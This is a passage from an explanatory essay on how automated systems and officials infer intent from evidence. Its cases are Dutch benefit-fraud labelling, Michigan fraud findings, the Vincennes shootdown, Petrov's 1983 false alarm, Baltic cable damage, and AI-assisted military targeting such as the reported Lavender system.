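Software played a larger part when people sought help with all their debts at once. From March 2015, if a client's debt exceeded a threshold, a program automatically notified the debt counsellor that the authority would not cooperate, with reasons such as culpable conduct or a lack of good faith. From 2016, the program referred debts between a lower and an upper threshold to an employee, who saw a pop-up window listing possible grounds for refusal. This design could easily encourage automation bias. Refusals above the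 upper threshold were still automatic. The authority did not record which letters an employee had reviewed, and in 2021 it began to analyse about 400,000 letters.

Officials did assess many of the requests for personal plans, but many of these officials were new or temporary staff who knew little about debt collection, and the auditors found no internal checks on whether they followed the procedures. As in Michigan, failing to answer letters could eventually lead to the label. Staff were told to refuse personal plans to parents who had used a childcare organisation called Twins, and to assess their intent, because the authority had found or strongly suspected forged documents in most of these cases. This penalised parents before their intent had been assessed, and applied what was probably true of most Twins parents to all of them.

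The audit does not establish what share of the labels was unjustified. It started from the government's admission in 2020 that the authority had often applied the label wrongly. The auditors examined how officials had set and used the thresholds but did not judge each parent's conduct. They found hardly any supporting documents for the years before 2016, partly because the authority had cleared out files in 2018 to comply with privacy law. In Belastingdienst's *Onderzoeksrapport ADR* (2021), the responsible ministers told parliament that labelling people without an assessment should never have happened.

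### Why a person in the process was not enough

Both agencies often identified a real discrepancy or debt, then wrongly inferred intent from it. Michigan's averaged wages are an important exception because averaging could create a false discrepancy, and the Dutch audit did not check whether people owed the sums in question. But even if the records had been perfect, an unanswered letter or a debt of €3,001 would not have proved intent.

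People wrote the Michigan questionnaire and its scoring rules, and set the Dutch thresholds. Officials handling individual cases then had to follow those rules, often without hearing from the claimant. Having a person judge intent achieves little if that person has no evidence beyond the mismatch and no authority to conclude that intent is unproven.

Requiring a separate reason for each finding of intent might have helped more. An official in the Dutch collection centre could not have completed 920 files by citing a managers' decision, and Michigan's second notice would have needed an explanation. Officials under pressure could still have copied a stock phrase into every file, so someone would have had to check a sample of the reasons.

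### Frauds that a separate procedure might have missed

A procedure that treated overpayment and intent separately would probably have let some dishonest claimants escape a penalty. Nobody can calculate how many from these records, because Michigan's reviews covered only people the agency had already found guilty of fraud, not dishonest claimants it had missed. The agency upheld about 18,900 findings in the full review, but upholding or overturning a finding did not prove whether the claimant had intended to commit fraud.

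The agency could have learned more by choosing flagged cases at random, investigating each one thoroughly, and comparing the results with what each procedure would have decided. It would also have needed a random sample of unflagged claims. In the meantime, it could have asked people to repay genuine overpayments without accusing them of fraud. If it then missed a fraud, the state would have lost the penalty and perhaps some deterrence, but it might still have recovered the benefits it had paid.

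Even admissions of fraud are hard to interpret. Two plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit admitted fraud when they settled their debts with the agency during bankruptcy. One of them had received a bill for more than $32,000 and agreed to pay about $6,800. She may have been guilty, but an innocent person facing the same bill would also have had a strong reason to accept the settlement.

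## Military and seabed-cable incidents

Michigan eventually returned some of the money it had wrongly taken, but a captain cannot undo a missile launch, and he may have only minutes to judge what the crew of an approaching aircraft intends. After some military incidents, investigators have been able to compare what the sensors recorded with what people believed at the time.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

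On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar and computers to track many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's tapes with the crew's testimony.

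The airliner took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a sharp turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in its combat information centre. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
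|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet at the decision to fire | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder code | One that civilian and military aircraft can both use | Also one that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Route | Inside its air corridor, about three miles from the centre line | Turning towards the American ships |

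The belief that the airliner was an F-14 probably began when a sailor matched a real signal to the wrong aircraft. Warships send radio queries to aircraft, whose transponders reply with a code. The sailor aimed his equipment at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so it stayed aimed there for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground may have replied, and the atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. The sailor announced a possible F-14. Aegis never linked the military code to the airliner, but much of the team accepted the identification.

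They had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action over the 4 July weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi missile strike had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before. Standing instructions also required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The label depended only on where the aircraft had come from, although it sounded like a finding about the aircraft itself.

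The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, did not think the F-14 error was critical. He reasoned that without it, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the default label was at least as dangerous as the false identification. General George Crist, the regional commander, promised to have the instructions corrected.

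Much of the other evidence fitted an airliner as well as an attacker. The Vincennes was about a mile from the centre line of the air route to Dubai, so an airliner on that route would have flown almost straight towards it. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Some were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" on a military frequency, and ships arriving in the Gulf had been briefed that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on it. Others went out on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor it. Like an unanswered questionnaire in Michigan, silence therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one.

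In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the crew member who passed on information about aircraft began reporting that this one was losing height. His own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the correct height on his console but did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

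The team would have expected an attacking aircraft to dive. If the crew member reported a dive because he was already sure of an attack, his report was not new evidence of an attack, but the captain could not have known that. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also tracked the airliner. Its captain noted a height of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, based on how close it would come to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. He too was judging the danger, but from the correct height. His task was also easier because his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

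The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. The chairman thought they probably did not determine the decision to fire, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

*The Vicennes incident* examines another explanation for the reports of a descent, that someone confused the computer's number for the airliner with another aircraft's. The timeline in the US Department of Defense report shows how this could have happened. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number Sides was using. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who then called up the old number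 would have seen the wrong aircraft's height, and the tapes show that one operator did so for five seconds. Fogarty found that the data network had not given two aircraft the same number, but a person could still have used an old one.

On either explanation, Aegis had the correct height, but the captain's large screens could not show it. Fogarty recommended adding height to the display, and the chairman suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending". Either change would have helped the captain see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending as he judged its intent, without requiring the software to decide whether it was hostile.

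### The Soviet missile alarm of September 1983

A belief about intent seems to have led people on the Vincennes to misreport an event, but five years earlier, reasoning about intent had helped a Soviet officer recognise a false alarm.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow. The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The alarm indicated that an American missile had been launched, and four more alerts followed. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest", and the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer's output. Petrov told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, and he knew he was right when nothing had happened after 23 minutes.

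Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* explains that he had been briefed many times that an American nuclear attack would be massive, but the system showed only five missiles. Ground radar did not confirm a launch, though it could detect missiles only well after they had taken off. He also told the BBC that the alarm had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that he was not sure a real launch could have done so under the circumstances. Passing many checks is weak evidence if they all rely on the same satellite. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a missile launch.

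The number of missiles mattered because of what it implied about an attacker's plans. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer starts with even odds between a deliberate attack and a technical fault. He thinks the system would have a 2% chance of showing five missiles or fewer if the United States had attacked, and a 40% chance if the system were faulty. The likelihood ratio is 2% divided by 40%, or 1 to 20. Because he started with even odds, the odds of an attack are now also 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%.

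While the missiles would still be below the horizon, radar silence is not evidence either way. Suppose that, some minutes later, radar would miss only 5% of real attacks and would almost never give a false alarm. If it still detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall from 1:20 to about 1:400, a probability of about 0.25%.

The 2% is an estimate of how the American government would behave, and a better satellite could not provide it. The base rate of nuclear attacks also depends partly on intent, because they happen only if someone decides to launch them. Anyone estimating how likely one is on a given night has to consider whether a government wants a war. For deliberate acts like this, it is impossible to strictly separate events from intent.

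The same reasoning can fail if the beliefs behind it are wrong. An officer who accepted the premise of RYaN, the KGB's search for signs of a Western attack, might have started with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an attack. Seeing only five missiles would have lowered those odds only to even. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could also have begun with one, perhaps aimed at command posts. The small number of missiles was evidence only against a planned war. If a crew had launched five missiles without orders, the display would have looked the same.

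Petrov may not have been very confident in his judgement. In the Associated Press' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had been only "50/50" and had needed to decide how reliable the computer's information was. The same article quotes Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, who thought Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. If so, Petrov's judgement still stopped a dangerous false report from going further, but it was not the only safeguard against nuclear war.

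A designer could try to put Petrov's reasoning into the software by making it lower the odds that a warning of a small attack is real. An officer who did not know this might apply the same argument again. In the example, he would divide the odds by 20 twice and reach 1 to 400 before receiving any radar data. People can combine evidence correctly only if they know what the software has already taken into account.

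A better alert would report the physical evidence and how strongly it favours a launch over known causes of false alarms, such as reflected sunlight. It could read: "Five heat sources consistent with missile launches; one satellite; sun at an angle known to cause false alarms; radar cannot yet see this area." The officer could then enter his own estimate of how likely a launch was, with his reasons, in a separate field. The original detection would stay in the record, so anyone who disagreed with him could reassess the same evidence.

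The system could also let officers cite beliefs about intent as a reason to check an event or delay a response, but never to overwrite a measurement. Petrov's doubts led him to question a detection, while the Vincennes crew's fears seem to have led them to misreport an altitude that the radar had measured correctly. Delay can be dangerous, since a captain facing a real attacker may lose his ship while he waits. In the Soviet case, if Dvorkin is right, the leadership would have waited for the radar anyway.

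Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, pairs the 1983 alarm with another prominent early-warning event, the launch of a Black Brant rocket in January 1995. This time Russian radar correctly detected a rocket. Norway had launched it for scientific research and announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A more accurate radar would not have shown them that the launch was harmless.

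### Broken cables in the Baltic Sea

In peacetime, investigators may have months to study an incident, but they can still fail to establish intent. Since 2023, several ships have damaged cables or pipelines on the Baltic seabed by dragging their anchors. Investigators can often identify the ship quickly, because merchant ships broadcast their positions and cable operators know when a connection failed.

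| Ship and date of damage | What happened | What officials concluded about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear, October 2023 | Its anchor damaged a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia | A Chinese inquiry blamed a storm, and Hong Kong prosecutors later charged the captain with criminal damage |
| Yi Peng 3, November 2024 | It dragged an anchor for about 330 km, and two data cables broke | Swedish accident investigators could not decide |
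| Eagle S, December 2024 | It dragged an anchor for about 100 km and cut several cables | A Finnish court dismissed the charges in October 2025 |
| Vezhen, January 2025 | Its anchor damaged a cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland | Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage |
| Fitburg, December 2025 | Finnish authorities found it with its anchor chain in the water after a cable to Estonia failed | Finnish police seized the ship and opened a criminal investigation |

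The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority published its findings on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese bulk carrier, in April 2025. The Associated Press ran the headline *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea cables* (2025), which could reassure a reader. The Record's headline, *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break*, could cause alarm. Both headlines were accurate, because the investigators had too little evidence to determine whether the damage was accidental or deliberate.

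China led the inquiry, and Sweden took part as an observer. According to The Record, the Swedish investigators visited the ship under time pressure and could not examine its surveillance images or its voyage data recorder (the ship's black box). Chinese officials attended the few crew interviews. In the terms US intelligence analysts use, the investigators could have high confidence that the ship had dragged its anchor but only low confidence in any explanation of why.

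They considered that the crew might have released the anchor to damage equipment on the seabed, although doing so from a moving ship would have endangered whoever operated the winch, or that the anchor might have come loose because the crew had secured it badly. The winch and the chain's storage compartment were undamaged, which counted to some extent against an accident. So did the day and a half that the ship had dragged the anchor without anyone discovering it. An expert quoted by Lloyd's List (2025), a shipping publication, called it "highly implausible" that the crew had not noticed.

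That objection is strong against an accident that nobody noticed, but the crew might have noticed that the anchor had fallen accidentally and sailed on, perhaps to avoid a delay. They would then be guilty of serious recklessness without having set out to cut a cable. Investigators would need to establish what the crew knew at several points during the voyage, and the missing recordings might have helped.

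Swedish authorities had much better evidence about the Vezhen, which they seized after a cable to Gotland broke in January 2025. According to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025), investigators questioned many people, seized and analysed objects, and examined the ship as a crime scene. They also analysed the ship's black box and video of an anchor that had dropped from its bracket. Prosecutors concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the damage, and released the ship about a week after the incident.

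In both cases, a ship's anchor had apparently broken a cable, and politicians or the police suspected sabotage. The main difference was that Swedish investigators could search one ship thoroughly and question its crew, but not the other. Better seabed sensors would not have made up for that lack of access, although they might have brought the coastguard to the scene sooner.

Finland seized the oil tanker Eagle S on suspicion of cutting an electricity cable and several data cables on Christmas Day 2024. It released the ship the following March but kept three crew members in the country while police investigated them. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who denied wrongdoing. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because the damage had occurred outside Finnish territorial waters. The court held that prosecutors had not proved intent, and that any charge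 of negligence was a matter for the country where the ship was registered or for the crew's home countries. Intent therefore affected both whether the men were guilty and which country could try them. The prosecutors moved to appeal.

Some observers see the number of incidents as evidence of a Russian campaign. A cluster makes sabotage more likely if such accidents are rare. But fishing gear and anchors damage cables around the world every year, and a rise in the number of badly maintained ships sailing through the Baltic would also cause more accidents. People have also paid far more attention to cable breaks since 2023. The Record reported in its article on the Yi Peng 3 that European governments were increasingly confident that the incidents had been accidental and not directed by Russia.

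A careful saboteur would probably make the damage look accidental, so an apparent accident is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be if nobody had a reason to fake one. But that doesn't make an apparent accident suspicious. Investigators who count both signs of sabotage and signs of an accident as evidence of sabotage will reach the same conclusion whatever they find.

Coastguards can often respond to cable damage without knowing whether it was deliberate. If a ship slows down for no clear reason and a cable fails beneath it, they can send a patrol boat, radio the crew and ask them to check the anchor. Those steps protect the next cable whether the crew are saboteurs or careless. Governments need to establish intent before they punish a crew or accuse another state, but those decisions can usually wait for the evidence.

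### Classifying people as fighters

Armed forces also use software to decide whom to attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A decision support system gives information to people who decide whether to attack. It can describe a situation, forecast what will happen or recommend an action.

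Each of these functions goes further beyond the events than the last. "This phone was in this building at 14:02" describes an event, and an analyst can check it against other records. "This phone belongs to a fighter" is an inference about a person, drawn from many events that may each be innocent. "Attack this building" adds judgements about law, military value and the risk to everyone nearby.

Classifying someone as a fighter differs somewhat from judging his motive. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's reading of the law of war, members of an armed group can be lawful targets if their continuous role is to fight. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Membership is therefore partly a matter of fact that may be provable. But a clerk, a medic and a gunman may all work for the same organisation and phone the same people, so a pattern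 of calls can be poor evidence of what a particular member does. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the law requires attackers to presume that he is.

The best-known dispute concerns Lavender, a system used by the Israeli military in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The software reportedly scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A book by a senior Israeli intelligence officer suggested that such software could use features like being in a messaging group with a known militant, or frequently changing phones and addresses.

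Those features may mean something very different in a war. People whose homes have been bombed move repeatedly, and families share or replace telephones. Once hundreds of thousands of people have fled, a change of address that was good evidence of membership in peacetime could have a likelihood ratio close to one. The software could still record every move correctly but become much worse at identifying fighters.

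The officers told Abraham that a check of several hundred people had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. They also said that some reviewers spent only about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At a 90% accuracy rate, 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. The 90% figure also depends on the definition of a militant. One source said the system's training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the results also counted such workers as militants, they would not have recorded marking them as an error.

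The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. The two accounts differ about what the software produced and what people did with it. Outsiders could test them against a random sample of target files showing the software's output, the other evidence, how long the review took and who approved the attack, but no such sample is public.

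Having a person approve each target provides little protection if they see only a name, a score and a recommendation. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each person can approve 180 an hour, while one who spends half an hour can approve two. There is therefore a trade-off between the number of attacks and the quality of the reviews. Blanchard and Bruun explain that a mistaken identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas one by a decision support system causes harm only if people act on it. This difference protects civilians only to the extent that people sometimes reject the system's recommendations, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias could turn a person into a passive approver.

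### What researchers recommend, and how software might protect civilians

Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at SIPRI, recommend that governments consider whether decision support systems need their own international negotiations. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years, and they could add decision support systems to those talks, start a new process or take no specific approach. Whichever they choose, Blanchard and Bruun want them to use what they learned from the weapons talks about human oversight and accountability, and to commission research on problems that were not explored there. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants decision support systems to support human judgement in decisions about the use of force rather than replace it. It also made a submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI in April 2025.

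*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes more specific rules for the United States. They note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that only recommends targets. They would make a named person accountable for each attack involving such software, and require people to review every target it generates at each stage. They also want legal reviews, better training, and records that let investigators reconstruct how the software reached its output. They would require more testing because some systems rely on commercial AI models that may not have been tested enough for this use.

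Their proposals on accountability and records would help investigators afterwards, as the Aegis tapes helped Fogarty. The proposals would do less to prevent a mistake if the named person lacked the time or authority to reject a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise part of this problem, noting that the software can narrow the options before a person considers them. A stronger rule would require evidence from outside the system before an attack on a person and set a minimum time for reviewing that evidence. Commanders could reasonably object that some targets will escape during the delay, so the rule might need an exception for an immediate threat to life.

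There is also a humanitarian argument for faster software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical officer whose target is about to move. The system produces new options using the aircraft already in the area, flags the available weapon's larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of the risk to civilians. Without the software, the officer might have to use an outdated estimate or none, and might overlook a nearby clinic that a program could find in seconds.

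A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how useful such help might be. American drone operators followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State attacker. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspicious containers he had loaded probably held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake, and that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the area, though the child was easy to miss.

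Software that reported "possible child entering the courtyard" might have stopped the attack. It would not have needed to decide whether Ahmadi was a terrorist, and a false alarm would usually only have delayed the attack. A clear report on the Vincennes that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 people. In both cases, people had already formed a view of someone's intent, and software could have reported an event that counted against an attack.

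The benefit also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force carries out ten strikes a week and kills an average of two civilians in each. If software halves that average but also lets the force find, approve and strike 40 targets a week, the number of civilians killed each week rises from 20 to 40. To show that its software protects civilians, an army therefore has to publish total harm as well as harm per strike. It also has to investigate who the dead were without relying on the classification that led to the attack.
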